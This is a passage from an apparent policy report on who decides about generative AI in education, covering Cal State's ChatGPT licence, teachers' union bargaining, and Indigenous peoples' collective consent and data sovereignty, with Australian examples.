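In late May 2026 Cal State told academics that it had renewed the licence for three years at $13 million a year, according to EdSource (2026). The new contract allows for up to 675,000 users, including graduates for a year after they leave. The university's FAQ gives the price as $1.60 per user, compared with $8.00 a month from the nearest competitor. The $1.60 matches $13 million a year only if it is also a monthly price and all 675,000 accounts are counted. By September about 47% of students and staff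 had activated an account, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026). That is roughly 250,000 people, so the cost is about $4.30 a month for each, which is still a good price but well above the official figure.

Opponents of Cal State's ChatGPT licence delivered a petition in January. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* that by March over 3,000 people had signed it, including more than 1,600 Cal State academics, students and graduates. The opponents argued that ChatGPT was not designed for education and that a university facing $144 million in cuts could not afford it. Two professors at Chico, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, defended the licence, arguing that without it students who could not pay would have to use a limited free version and everyone's data would be less secure.

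Clark dismissed the petition as unrepresentative. He pointed out that the advisory committee had unanimously recommended renewal, and that most respondents to the survey said AI had helped their work. Over 94,000 people, about 18% of the university, answered the survey, far more than answered the AAUP's. But it included no question on whether Cal State should spend millions on ChatGPT, though one could easily have been added. The answers were also mixed. About 64% of students said AI had helped their learning, but about 65% doubted that it was benefiting education overall. Among academics, 56% reported a positive effect on their work and, in a separate question, 52% reported a negative one.

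The committee's vote is better evidence of consultation because it came before the decision. Cal State also published its reasons for choosing OpenAI again, so the renewal met the tests of consultation discussed earlier better than the original purchase did. Its weak point is that Cal State names the committee in its account but does not explain how the members were chosen or what they heard from the people they were meant to represent.

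Students had a different complaint from the academics. *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026), by the Cal State Student Association, discusses the licence and the survey. EdSource quotes the association's concern that some professors encouraged AI while others punished "any perceived use of it". The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that one of the association's officers described students' struggles with AI detectors that wrongly flag their work, and LAist reports that students also wanted more say in systemwide AI policy. The inconsistency between professors comes directly from academic freedom, because a student with five courses may face five sets of rules if each academic sets the rules for her own course.

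In June 2026 the California Faculty Association (2026) proposed adding protections to its contract so that only a human could be the instructor responsible for a course, and academics could decide on "the reasonable use or non-use of AI" in their teaching. It also proposed that the scope of AI use in each course "should be communicated to students", which would help with the confusion but not the inconsistency. A bill in the state legislature, SB 928, would also require human instructors, and in June it was close to passing with no lawmaker opposed.

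Cal State's July counter-offer conceded almost nothing enforceable. Its *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) consists of "general, aspirational principles" and is "not intended to create new rights or obligations". The university's proposed *Preamble* (2026) to the wider contract shows why the two sides are arguing about different things. It limits the contract to wages, hours and other terms of employment, but also quotes a state law that recognises joint decision-making between academics and administrators. A purchase can fall outside the contract and still be the kind of decision the law treats as joint.

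Farzan (2026) reports in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1* that on 3 December the Cal State faculty union announced an indefinite strike from 1 February 2027 unless it gets a new contract. About 97% of the members who voted had authorised the strike. Pay and academic freedom are also at issue, so the vote does not measure opposition to ChatGPT. The union cannot strike until a formal fact-finding process ends, and a hearing is set for 10 December.

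### Is shared governance too slow?

An administrator could defend quick decisions like Cal State's first purchase by arguing that AI products change every few months while academic committees take a year or more, so a product will have changed by the time a senate votes on it. The administrator could add that waiting does harm, because students meanwhile use free tools with weak privacy protection.

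Curriculum committees can act quickly on generative AI. Leaders at Creighton University, a private university in Nebraska, wanted to add learning goals on the subject to the general education that all undergraduates take. The curriculum committees, each college and the provost approved the goals within a single academic year, according to Government Technology's *Implementing AI for Higher Ed*, although the curriculum had seen no major change in the previous 15 years. Students now study AI in a first-year advising course, a compulsory communication course and a course in their own subject.

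The Creighton example shows that a full process can be completed in a year when leaders want it to be, but not that most are. The account comes from the director of Creighton's core curriculum, speaking at a webinar on adopting AI, and such events rarely invite universities whose proposals failed in committee. He stressed that the university had to spend money on training academics. Creighton is also far smaller than Cal State, and its leaders started the process, so the committees may have received a well-prepared proposal. Gettysburg College, which began with open discussions among academics and students, is starting a three-year programme and will define its overall approach only in the later stages.

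Creighton was also deciding what to teach, and universities have had committees for that for generations. They have no such process for approving a licence. Still, Creighton's timetable would have fitted Cal State's renewal, because nearly 16 months passed between the announcements of the first and second contracts. A university could buy a short pilot quickly and require the senate's approval before renewing it. That would answer most of the worry about speed, since the products change every few months but the contracts usually last for years.

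Alex Watkins, who co-chairs the AI committee at Austin Community College in Texas, argues in EdTech's *Determining the Roles Required for Effective AI Governance in Higher Ed* (2026) that a community-based policy takes less time to implement than a top-down one. His committee includes academics, students, IT staff and the college's shared governance associations. The claim is plausible, because people who helped write a rule need less persuading to follow it, but he offers no comparison to support it, and the magazine belongs to a company that sells technology to universities.

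### Bargaining over AI in Massachusetts schools

Most schoolteachers have no senate that can delay decisions, so their unions try to win a say over technology through collective bargaining. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's campaign toolkit of November 2026 gives union locals sample contract language for teachers, support staff, university academics and other university employees. Besides the moratorium resolution already mentioned, it includes two others for school committees, the state's elected school boards. One combines a moratorium with rules for approving tools, and the other has only the approval rules.

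Teachers' say over AI depends largely on whether it is a mandatory or a permissive subject of bargaining. An employer must negotiate over a mandatory subject, such as pay, if the union asks, but may refuse to discuss a permissive one, such as what pupils learn. In a leaflet reproduced in the toolkit, the Somerville Educators' Union asserts that AI is a mandatory subject and not a matter for the school committee alone. Its wording ("we would assert") suggests that it expects opposition. The union seems likely to win where software marks work or monitors teachers, since these uses directly affect teachers' duties. A tutoring program that pupils use at home is a harder case. The union adds that its last contract covered pupils' learning conditions even though these were only a permissive subject, so a strong union may be able to bargain over AI without winning the legal argument.

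The Somerville union demands an immediate pause on generative AI until the two sides agree on contract language and policies for students. It also demands that a process for choosing technology follow, involving everyone affected. The pause would take tools away from pupils who had no part in the negotiations, so a district that accepted it would still need to consult them.

The sample information request is perhaps the toolkit's most useful document. State law lets a union request the information it needs to represent its members. The sample asks for every AI program in use or already chosen, what each one does, what data it collects, and the job titles of staff who do related work. New York's education department withheld a similar list from its working group, citing agreements with suppliers. A union with a legal right to relevant information is harder to refuse than a volunteer on a committee.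 At Alder Park, such a request in September might have revealed the clause on new features months before a parent found it.

Unions elsewhere have already won some terms on generative AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) lists a 2026 agreement that bars Eastern Illinois University from cutting union jobs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. The university still has some room, because it can usually attribute a layoff to the budget. The agreement also doesn't give academics a vote on which tools the university buys.

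### Whom the union speaks for

A common objection is that unions speak for staff and not for students, which is an accurate description of their legal role. Members elect the leaders, pay the dues and vote on the contract, and a union that sacrificed their jobs for students' convenience would be failing them. But the interests of staff and students often coincide. A rule that a human must teach each course, for example, protects both the lecturer's job and the student's chance to ask her a question.

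The interests of school staff and students can conflict, as in Sacramento. The union there objected to advice that AI is better than nothing when a counsellor isn't available. It had good reason to worry about outsourcing counsellors' work and the safety of chatbots for distressed students. But a student who couldn't get an appointment might have wanted that advice, and no student took part in the settlement. Similarly, in Vermont, the teachers' union opposed letting parents opt out of school technology because opt-outs would mean extra preparation for teachers.

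Unions have interests of their own, which is a good reason to give students their own seats. It is a poor reason to leave unions out, because administrators have their own interests too, including the branding that Cal State's planners had in mind. Students can write sensible rules, as the Maryland graduate students did, but they cannot compel a university to negotiate. In New York, parents and teachers campaigned together and won a moratorium, with each group speaking for itself.

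### Who pays for teachers' training

Teachers who take part in decisions about AI need to understand it, and AI companies have offered to pay for their training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City affiliate announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan was to train 400,000 teachers, about a tenth of those in the United States, over five years.

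The practical case for accepting the money is that most American teachers have had no formal guidance on AI, districts have little to spend on it, and a union that runs the training can decide what to teach. Otherwise, teachers may get company-run sessions, like those Google provides in Utah, or workshops like the ones Cal State academics described to Mills Rodrigo, which covered general uses of AI but offered little on using it in a classroom.

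Critics can point to medicine, where studies have found that doctors who accept even small gifts from drug companies tend to prescribe more of those companies' products, though this may be partly because companies court doctors who already like their drugs. Having several rival companies sponsor a course for teachers should reduce the pull towards any one chatbot, but the sponsors all still have an interest in teachers using chatbots. Even an accurate course can leave out whether a class would do better without them.

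The AAUP committee would avoid the problem by having the institution pay for training and the elected oversight body approve it. Universities can probably afford that more easily than small school districts. A district or union that takes company money can still keep some independence if it chooses the trainers, publishes the agreement and teaching materials, and includes sessions on when to refuse a tool. The union also has to bargain over the same companies' products, and the AFT's model contract language includes a right to audit generative AI systems. Members could reasonably ask their leaders whether a sponsor has ever faced such an audit.

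## Indigenous peoples' collective right to consent

Indigenous peoples claim a say over generative AI on different grounds from teachers' unions, whose say comes from employment law and is mostly limited to matters that affect their members' work. Indigenous peoples governed themselves and taught their own children before the present states existed, and many later made treaties with those states. They hold that they never gave up the right to decide matters that concern them as peoples.

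Indigenous peoples object when officials treat them as one interested group among others. A district may weigh a group's interests against cost or convenience and decide against it, whereas a right restricts what the district may do. Suppose a Canadian school board receives letters about a chatbot from a parents' association, a chamber of commerce and a First Nation (an Indigenous nation in Canada that is neither Inuit nor Métis). If the board files these as three comments, it is treating a government as a lobby group. This is worse because Canada, Australia and the United States all took Indigenous children from their families and put them in institutions meant to replace their languages and customs, so an official's assurance that the school knows best carries little weight.

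Immigrant families and religious communities also want to pass on a culture, but they don't have the same right to consent. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, argues that Indigenous peoples' rights are general rights applied to peoples whom states dispossessed, rather than new ones. The main general rights are self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination. This explains why Indigenous peoples' claim concerns the power to govern as well as culture. Other minorities may have good claims too, but would usually base them on religious freedom or equal treatment.

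### Four articles of the UN Declaration

The United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to four. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it and later reversed their positions. The declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself, though a state can write it into its own law. Four of its 46 articles matter most for AI in schools.

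Under Article 14, Indigenous peoples may establish and control their own schools, and teach in their own languages and in their own way. A tribal council that runs a school can therefore choose or refuse a chatbot for it, much as a school board can. The same article gives individual Indigenous children the right to all levels of state education without discrimination.

Most Indigenous children attend schools that someone else runs, and in those schools Articles 18 and 19 matter more. Article 18 gives peoples the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Article 19 requires states to "consult and cooperate in good faith" with a people's own institutions to obtain its free, prior and informed consent before adopting legislative or administrative measures that may affect it. These measures include both a ministry's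 AI policy and a moratorium on AI.

Article 31 concerns both the inputs and the outputs of a chatbot. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including oral traditions, literatures and designs, and the intellectual property in them.

### Free, prior and informed

Suppose a school district wants to buy a reading app that will include stories from a nearby Indigenous nation. The Expert Mechanism divides the consent standard into conditions that the district can check one at a time.

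Consent is free only if nobody coerces or manipulates the nation, and the nation chooses its own representatives and helps design the process. If a superintendent asks for consent and mentions in the same meeting that the language programme's budget is under review, that consent is probably not free, because the nation could take the remark as a threat.

"Prior" means before any other decision that lets the proposal go ahead, and early enough for the nation to use its own procedures. Many districts would find this the most inconvenient condition. If the nation's council meets every two months and wants to hear from its elders first, a three-week consultation like Alder Park's is too short.

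To be informed, the nation needs accurate information, in a language its members understand, about the project's size, purpose and possible harms, and about whether anyone can reverse it. The nation may also need money for independent advice. The reading app would be hard to reverse, because stories are as hard to remove from a trained model as pupils' essays are.

Consent must be stated explicitly, so silence does not count as it would under an opt-out. The nation must be able to accept or reject each relevant part of the project, and the agreement should set dates for review and renewal. If the supplier later adds a feature that writes new stories in the style of the old ones, the district must ask for the nation's consent again.

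These conditions resemble those for a parent's or student's consent, but the nation gives this consent collectively. According to the Expert Mechanism, the nation's individual members can neither hold nor exercise the right.

### Who governs the data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their lands and their knowledge. Data sovereignty ordinarily means that data is subject to the laws of the nation where it is stored, but Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, says Indigenous data sovereignty subjects data to the laws of the nation it came from. If a school in Auckland records Māori pupils reading aloud and a company stores the recordings in Oregon, they would ordinarily be subject to American law, but under Indigenous data sovereignty they would be subject to Māori authority.

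The best-known general statement is the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Its drafters met in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. They were responding to the FAIR principles, which tell researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They thought FAIR made sharing easier without considering who gains from it or who held the power when researchers collected the data.

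According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the committee behind a Canadian health survey devised OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns personal information. It may control research from start to finish, see data about itself wherever the data are held, and physically hold the data. The committee added possession last, so that a community could enforce its ownership by holding the data. OCAP applies to First Nations, not to all Indigenous peoples, and each nation may interpret it differently.

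Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) define Māori data as digital or digitisable information from or about Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. Under the principles, this data should be collected and used with free, prior and informed consent, and where consent is less definite, governance must be stronger to compensate. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extend this approach to algorithms.

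| Statement | Central claim | What a school buying a chatbot would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | The people concerned should benefit from data and have authority over it | Show what the people gains, get its agreement to the use of its data, and record where cultural material came from and what limits apply to its reuse |
| OCAP | A First Nation owns and controls its information and should be able to hold it | Give the nation access to what the supplier holds about its members, let it decide who else may see this, and keep the data where the nation has physical control |
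| Māori data sovereignty | Māori exercise authority over Māori data | Get consent for Māori data, choose storage in New Zealand whenever possible, and let Māori decide which material is restricted (*tapu*) or open (*noa*) |

OCAP's possession principle would be the hardest to satisfy. Most commercial chatbots run on the supplier's computers, so a standard school licence does not satisfy it. A nation could run a downloadable model on its own machines, but few districts would have planned for that. CARE is easier to satisfy on paper, which is a weakness because any supplier can describe its product as a collective benefit. CARE addresses this by calling for the people concerned to judge the benefits and harms.

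A school that finds three sets of principles confusing should begin with the rules of the Indigenous people concerned. In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance asks users to put those rules before CARE, and to treat CARE as a minimum that also covers data collected in the past. General AI guidelines are a poor substitute. In *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI*, Quince, Andersen and Day (2025) reviewed journals and reports on higher education and found that existing ethics frameworks for generative AI leave out collective ownership.

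### The argument for collective consent

At a UN panel on AI in July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, a regional federation, called on companies to stop the use of Indigenous knowledge, languages and cultural expressions without collective consent (AIPP (2026) published the statement). The argument for this demand needs four premises:

1. A people holds some of its knowledge in common.
2. Generative tools absorb that knowledge and imitate it.
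3. The effects fall on the people as a whole.
4. One member cannot give away what the group holds in common when the whole group bears the effects.

If all four are true, no single parent, pupil or author can waive the people's right.

The first premise sounds strange to people used to copyright, which normally protects an identifiable author for a limited time. Under copyright, anyone may use a very old story with no known author. But Western law does recognise some group rights. European law, for example, reserves the name Champagne for producers in one region, who hold the right together. The First Nations Information Governance Centre therefore overstates its case when it asserts that no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its information. The disagreement is about whether group rights should extend to stories and songs. The word "some" also limits the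 premise. An Indigenous novelist's plot is her own, but a ceremony she describes may not be.

Companies rarely publish a full list of what they trained a model on, so the evidence that models have absorbed Indigenous material is partly indirect. UBC's *AI Reflections*, an article by two staff members at the University of British Columbia, describes a plausible route. Researchers, governments and churches collected material from Indigenous communities without consent. Publishers printed it, libraries digitised it, and the automated programs that gather text for AI companies probably copied whatever was openly accessible. Imitation of Indigenous work is easier to observe. Rose Barrowcliffe, a Butchulla researcher interviewed in *Report calls for AI road map* (Ham, 2025), says that image generators asked for an "Aboriginal art work" mix styles that belong to different peoples.

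The best evidence for the third premise is an older dispute that the First Nations Information Governance Centre cites as a reason for OCAP. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its own origins. Each donor had signed individually, but the findings were about the whole tribe, including members who gave no blood. Arizona's university regents settled the case in 2010 for $700,000 and returned the samples. A chatbot's version of a sacred story similarly reaches children whose families never consented.

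Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A decision's effect on a group is not enough to require the group's consent. A man who publishes a memoir exposes his sisters' childhood as well as his own, and most of us accept that. But a people, unlike his family, has institutions for making such decisions, and often rules about who may tell a story and when. The argument works well for knowledge under such rules but badly for a member's own life or a pupil's own essay. Individual and collective permission are therefore separate. A Havasupai mother can agree to a chatbot account for her son, but she cannot permit the company to train on songs that the tribe keeps for ceremonies.

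### A teacher asks for a traditional story

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops held in March 2025 with 22 public-school educators on Oʻahu. One had used ChatGPT to organise a year's *moʻolelo*, traditional stories that the state's standards require pupils to learn. The class had read how Māui found the islands, but ChatGPT's version of that story included material from the one in which he captures the sun. Half of the participants had encountered bias when using generative AI for teaching, and one noticed that its pictures of Hawaiʻi always included people in hula skirts.

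The workshops opened with a talk on AI and its biases, and the organisers chose examples of misrepresentation, so participants had some prompting. However, the mixed-up story was the educator's own experience. Newer models may make such mistakes less often.

As chatbots become more accurate, they will misinform classes less, but the complaint about consent will become stronger. An accurate retelling may still reproduce a story that the chatbot's maker had no permission to use. To address both problems, the educators proposed tools that would trace a story's genealogy, meaning who told it and where it came from. A teacher who knows the source can find out whether the story's keepers share it with schools.

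Requiring this teacher to get a people's formal consent before a morning lesson would be unreasonable, and Article 19 is about measures that governments adopt, not worksheets. The duty fits the education department better. It could agree with Hawaiian organisations on a collection of stories for classroom use, and tell teachers to take stories from there instead of from a chatbot. Using the collection would take the teacher only a few seconds longer.

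### A product trained on recordings

Suppose a linguist recorded six elders in 1974 for a dictionary of their language. An archive now owns the tapes and licenses them to a company, which uses them to train a pronunciation tutor that it offers to schools. Everyone has acted lawfully, and the elders agreed to the recording.

They agreed to a dictionary, though, and under CARE whoever governs the data should consider possible future uses and record any limits on them. On the collective view, owning the tapes lets the archive decide who may sell copies, but the language community must still agree to the tutor. Some language projects already enforce this. *IKTRACE (2026)*, a paper on finding Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, describes the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which bars unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken improperly.

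A community can also make the tool itself. According to UBC, Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, asked intermediate speakers of Māori to record words and phrases, then used the recordings to build transcription and pronunciation tools. A licence based on *kaitiaki* (roughly, "guardian") opens the data and models only to people whose purposes fit Māori customs and values. The company's tutor and Te Hiku's may sound the same to a pupil, but they differ in who can refuse a buyer.

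Languages with few speakers have few recordings, so if a community refuses a company access to them and cannot afford its own project, its children may be left with learning tools only in English. The European Union's *Panel discussion on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* statement described AI as an opportunity to revive languages as well as a risk. The community is in the best position to weigh this, because the language is its own. But the children who would lose a tutor in their language seldom sit on the council, so the council should ask them. A school considering such a tool can ask the company who agreed to the recordings and for what use, and refuse to buy if it doesn't know.

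### A pupil wants what her people has refused

Leah, a hypothetical 16-year-old, belongs to a First Nation and attends a public school in a nearby town. Her nation's education authority has refused a chatbot because the company would not rule out training AI on pupils' work. Leah wants to use the chatbot for chemistry, and the district offers it to everybody else.

Leah's nation can cite Article 35 of the UN Declaration, under which a people may determine its members' responsibilities to their community, and Te Mana Raraunga's principles, which allow that collective rights will sometimes prevail over those of individuals. Leah can cite Article 14, which protects her from discrimination in state education, and Article 46, which requires respect for everyone's human rights in exercising the Declaration's rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child regards an Indigenous child's best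 interests as both an individual and a collective right, so neither side can be ignored, but this doesn't settle which should prevail.

The two-permission approach helps. Leah cannot let the company use the nation's stories because that knowledge is not hers to give, and the school should not ask her to enter them. Her chemistry revision contains none of that knowledge. If the district locked her account because of her descent while other pupils kept theirs, it would be hard to defend that as respect for Indigenous rights. A good district would negotiate a ban on training AI on any pupil's data, which would remove the nation's objection and protect Leah's classmates too.

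If the company refuses, it would be wrong to treat the position of Leah's nation as mere advice, since pupils' essays about family and community would go to the company along with their other work. The district could reasonably keep the tool out of lessons that deal with such subjects and let Leah decide with her parents whether to use it in chemistry. But in a school that the nation runs, the school authority can refuse the chatbot for everyone, as any school authority can, though Leah should get a hearing. The Committee on the Rights of the Child asks states to ensure that Indigenous children can take part effectively in decisions, including at school.

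### Who speaks for a people

School districts often ask whom they should contact for consent. A nation may have an elected council, hereditary leaders and an elders' group that disagree. Among Māori, an *iwi* (tribe) and a *hapū* (a smaller kin group within it) may both claim authority over the same story. Many Indigenous families live in cities far from any council.

The Expert Mechanism acknowledges that legitimate representatives can be hard to identify, partly because colonial governments weakened or abolished the institutions that used to make decisions. It warns that men may dominate some of the existing institutions, and wants women, young people and disabled people included. Mainly, it says that each Indigenous people should determine who represents it by its own procedures, and make clear at the start how it will decide and what level of agreement counts as consent. Several peoples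 in the Americas have published protocols setting out whom outsiders should consult and how.

When two councils both claim to represent an Indigenous nation, their dispute doesn't give the school district the right to decide for the nation, even if the district needs an answer soon. The district can wait or look for an arrangement both councils accept, as a school would if separated parents disagreed about a school trip. It must not invite one friendly Indigenous parent onto its technology committee and record her vote as her people's consent, which would be placation at best on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

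### Material that is already public

Much of the material at issue has been in libraries for a century. One objection to requiring consent is that if anyone can read a story online, training a chatbot on it does no new wrong, and it is unclear what consent could still achieve.

UBC's article replies that much of the material is public only because somebody took it. Article 11 of the Declaration supports this by requiring states to provide redress for cultural property taken without consent, which may include returning it. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, treats information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people look after but do not own. On that view, people remain responsible for information after it is published.

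The objection has some force where a people published the material themselves, for example in a textbook meant for all schools, though permission to read does not obviously include permission to imitate. It has much less force for a ceremony that a visitor recorded in secret. Consent can also still affect what schools do, because each year a school chooses which materials to hand out and which tools to pay for. It can stop assigning a story as homework even if it cannot remove the story from the internet.

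### Many nations in one classroom

A city classroom may include children from several Indigenous peoples, on land that belonged to another Indigenous people. Australia has hundreds of distinct Indigenous cultures. If a district needed the consent of six nations, and each independently agreed to 80% of proposals, all six would agree to only about 26% of them (0.8⁶).

The number of nations matters less once the district separates its decisions. Using one nation's story requires only that nation's consent. A contract for the whole district affects all six nations, but they may object to the same few terms, such as training AI on pupils' work or storing data abroad, and a single better contract could resolve those objections. Where nations want incompatible things, the district can apply the strictest rule to shared data and let each nation decide about its own material. A small nation could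 still hold up something the other five want by refusing, so a great deal depends on whether refusal is final.

### A veto or a duty to seek agreement

Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples obliges states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent. On one reading, the state must sincerely seek consent but may proceed without it. On the other, it may not proceed without consent, because otherwise there would be little point in seeking it.

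The Declaration's wording favours the first reading as a general rule. Article 10 prohibits relocation without consent, and Article 29 has a similar rule for storing hazardous materials on Indigenous land, but Article 19 is not worded as a prohibition. But this doesn't give states an outright right to ignore a refusal. The Expert Mechanism describes a sliding scale, on which a measure with a significant, direct impact on a people's life, land or resources needs that people's consent, and one with a smaller impact needs proper consultation aimed at agreement. A state that goes ahead without required consent must prove that doing so is necessary and proportionate. The Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing about a "veto" distracts from this.

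The scale works fairly well for schools. A new spelling checker is at the light end. A chatbot that teaches a nation's history to its children, or a model trained on its recordings, directly affects its culture, and the district should not proceed if the nation refuses. Saving money would be a poor justification, since the Expert Mechanism cites the former UN special rapporteur James Anaya's view that commercial purposes and raising revenue are not valid public objectives. Buying a general chatbot for every subject falls in between, and reasonable people will disagree about it. The Expert Mechanism is an advisory body, so its scale guides courts but does not bind them.

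If the duty is only to seek agreement, officials may treat consultation as a formality. For example, in a case about a Sámi man, Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of its decision, although the Parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worried that this would discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. One remedy is co-governance, in which a community shares the power to decide. Quince and colleagues want universities to adopt it in place of superficial consultation.

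The same duty applies when an authority restricts AI. A citywide halt on student-facing tools could switch off a pronunciation tutor that an Indigenous community had built for its own children. The city would have to negotiate with that community before the halt, and letting the community apply for an exemption afterwards would not be enough.

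## Indigenous consultation in practice in four countries

Authorities in Australia, Aotearoa New Zealand, Canada and the United States have made many written promises to Indigenous peoples, some of which now cover generative AI. A written promise is weak evidence that Indigenous peoples influenced a decision. The evidence is better if officials name the Indigenous body they worked with and explain what it changed, and better still if officials have accepted that body's refusal of something. One way to compare the four countries is therefore to ask whether the Indigenous party could have stopped the decision.

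### Australia's national framework

In February 2023 Australia's education ministers agreed that schools needed national guidance on generative AI, and that December they released the *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (Australian Department of Education, 2023). One of its 25 guiding statements directly concerns Indigenous culture. Under Statement 4.4, schools that use generative AI should respect the cultural rights of "various cultural groups", for example Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, the Australian term for a people's rights in its knowledge, stories, languages and art.

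Statement 4.4 treats Indigenous peoples as one cultural group among several, although they claim a right to govern. It also doesn't specify whose permission a teacher needs or where to ask for it. The framework mentions consent only once, in a statement about privacy. Under the framework, members of a school community should have opportunities to question how a school uses a tool, but nobody has the power to refuse one. The ministers called the document "aspirational", so a school that ignored statement 4.4 would not break any rule.

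Tamika Worrell, who teaches Indigenous studies at Macquarie University in Sydney, wrote in The Conversation in early 2024 that many Australian teachers find it hard to include Indigenous content and some treat it as a box to tick, which makes a chatbot an obvious shortcut. She noted that the framework affirmed Indigenous rights but thought teachers needed much more guidance to respect them.

A national taskforce with members from governments, the Catholic and independent school sectors and national education agencies wrote the framework. The taskforce thanked ten academics by name. The document lists the groups consulted as unions, teachers, students, industry, academics, and parent and school bodies. No Indigenous organisation appears among the taskforce's members or the listed groups.

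The ministers' announcement, the Australian Department of Education's *AI framework for schools released*, adds that First Nations people gave feedback on the July 2023 draft. That draft went out with the NSW Department of Education's *AI Consultation Paper* (2023), which invited comments to help refine the final version. The feedback therefore came early enough that it could have affected the framework, but the announcement doesn't name who gave it or explain what it changed. It may have influenced Statement 4.4, though nobody outside the process can tell. The people who gave feedback could not have stopped the ministers from approving the framework that October.

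The ministers had promised to review the framework at least every 12 months. They endorsed the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* in June 2025, about 18 months after the framework was published. The taskforce reviewed its own work, consulting governments, school sectors and national agencies, and was satisfied with it. The published summary lists six areas of national work, including workload, privacy and copyright, but does not mention Indigenous peoples.

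The taskforce could have consulted the more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners, community members and allies who met in Sydney in January 2025 to discuss the future of AI. They published the *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (2025) in March, three months before the ministers endorsed the review.

### Standards, state rules and a refusal by Queensland

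A standard for software suppliers may eventually have more effect than the framework. Education Services Australia, a company owned by the education ministers, has been writing a Responsible AI standard for assessing the ethics of products sold to schools. The standard draws on Australian government guidance, a risk assessment from the national science agency, and American and international standards. In its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) reported that Indigenous data sovereignty considerations "are being incorporated" while a few suppliers test the standard.

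That phrase doesn't specify who is doing the incorporating. If Indigenous organisations are, and the standard ends up requiring suppliers to show who agreed to the use of language recordings, the standard could stop a bad product before any school buys it. If the company's staff are adding a paragraph, the addition will probably change little. The government consulted ten agencies on its reply, none of them an Indigenous body. It also noted that the states, territories and non-government school authorities make the decisions about particular technologies.

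The Victorian Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* policy requires schools to tell staff and students not to use generative AI to imitate a cultural tradition in a disrespectful or offensive way. Teachers can be disciplined for breaking a department rule, so this is firmer than the national framework. However, the rule does not address permission, so a polite imitation of a story that its keepers never share would seem to be allowed. The school would also usually be the one to judge whether the imitation was polite.

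New South Wales has an Aboriginal body with a formal role in education, the NSW Aboriginal Education Consultative Group (AECG). According to its *Communique* (2025), the group endorsed the state's First Steps Strategy at a meeting on 10 October 2025 and was reviewing its partnership agreement with the education department. That month, the department was giving its own chatbot to public-school pupils from Year 5 up after a trial in 50 schools, according to its announcement, *Roll out of purpose-built AI education tool to NSW public school students*. It is unclear whether the department also asked the group to endorse the chatbot, which it could easily have done through the partnership.

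Australian education ministers worked more closely with Indigenous organisations on a draft First Nations Education Policy than they did on AI. The Education Ministers Meeting's July *Communiqué* (2026) names five national bodies that helped develop the draft, representing Indigenous education, children's services, principals, higher education and young people. Because they are named, readers can ask each one what it contributed and whether it supports the result.

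Even so, the power to refuse lay with the ministers. Queensland's government did not support the draft as a joint commitment, so the draft went out for more feedback without the backing of every state. The Indigenous organisations could also have withdrawn their support, which would have embarrassed the ministers, but the ministers would still have had the vote. At the same meeting, the ministers agreed that in October they would discuss AI in schools. The communiqué gives the Indigenous organisations no role in that discussion.

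### Monash University's rule

For now, Monash University in Melbourne tells its staff and students not to use AI tools when engaging with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander knowledges, cultures or data. No Australian government has gone this far. One of the university's two main reasons is that language models learn mostly from material written by non-Indigenous people, so they repeat those writers' mistakes and prejudices. The other is that developers have used some Indigenous languages and cultural works without consent. Monash promises to work with Indigenous colleagues on what should replace the rule.

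The best argument for the rule is that the university can lift a ban whenever its Indigenous colleagues are satisfied, but a sacred story is hard to remove from a trained model. This justifies a default ban during negotiations, even without evidence that a particular tool misuses what students type.

The rule's main problem is its breadth. "Engaging with" a culture could cover an essay on land rights, automatic captions on an Aboriginal lecturer's class, or an Aboriginal student's work on her own family's recordings. The statement has no exemption for communities that want to use AI on their own material, though they surely have the best claim to one. It also has no review date, so the moratorium could easily become permanent without anyone having to defend it.

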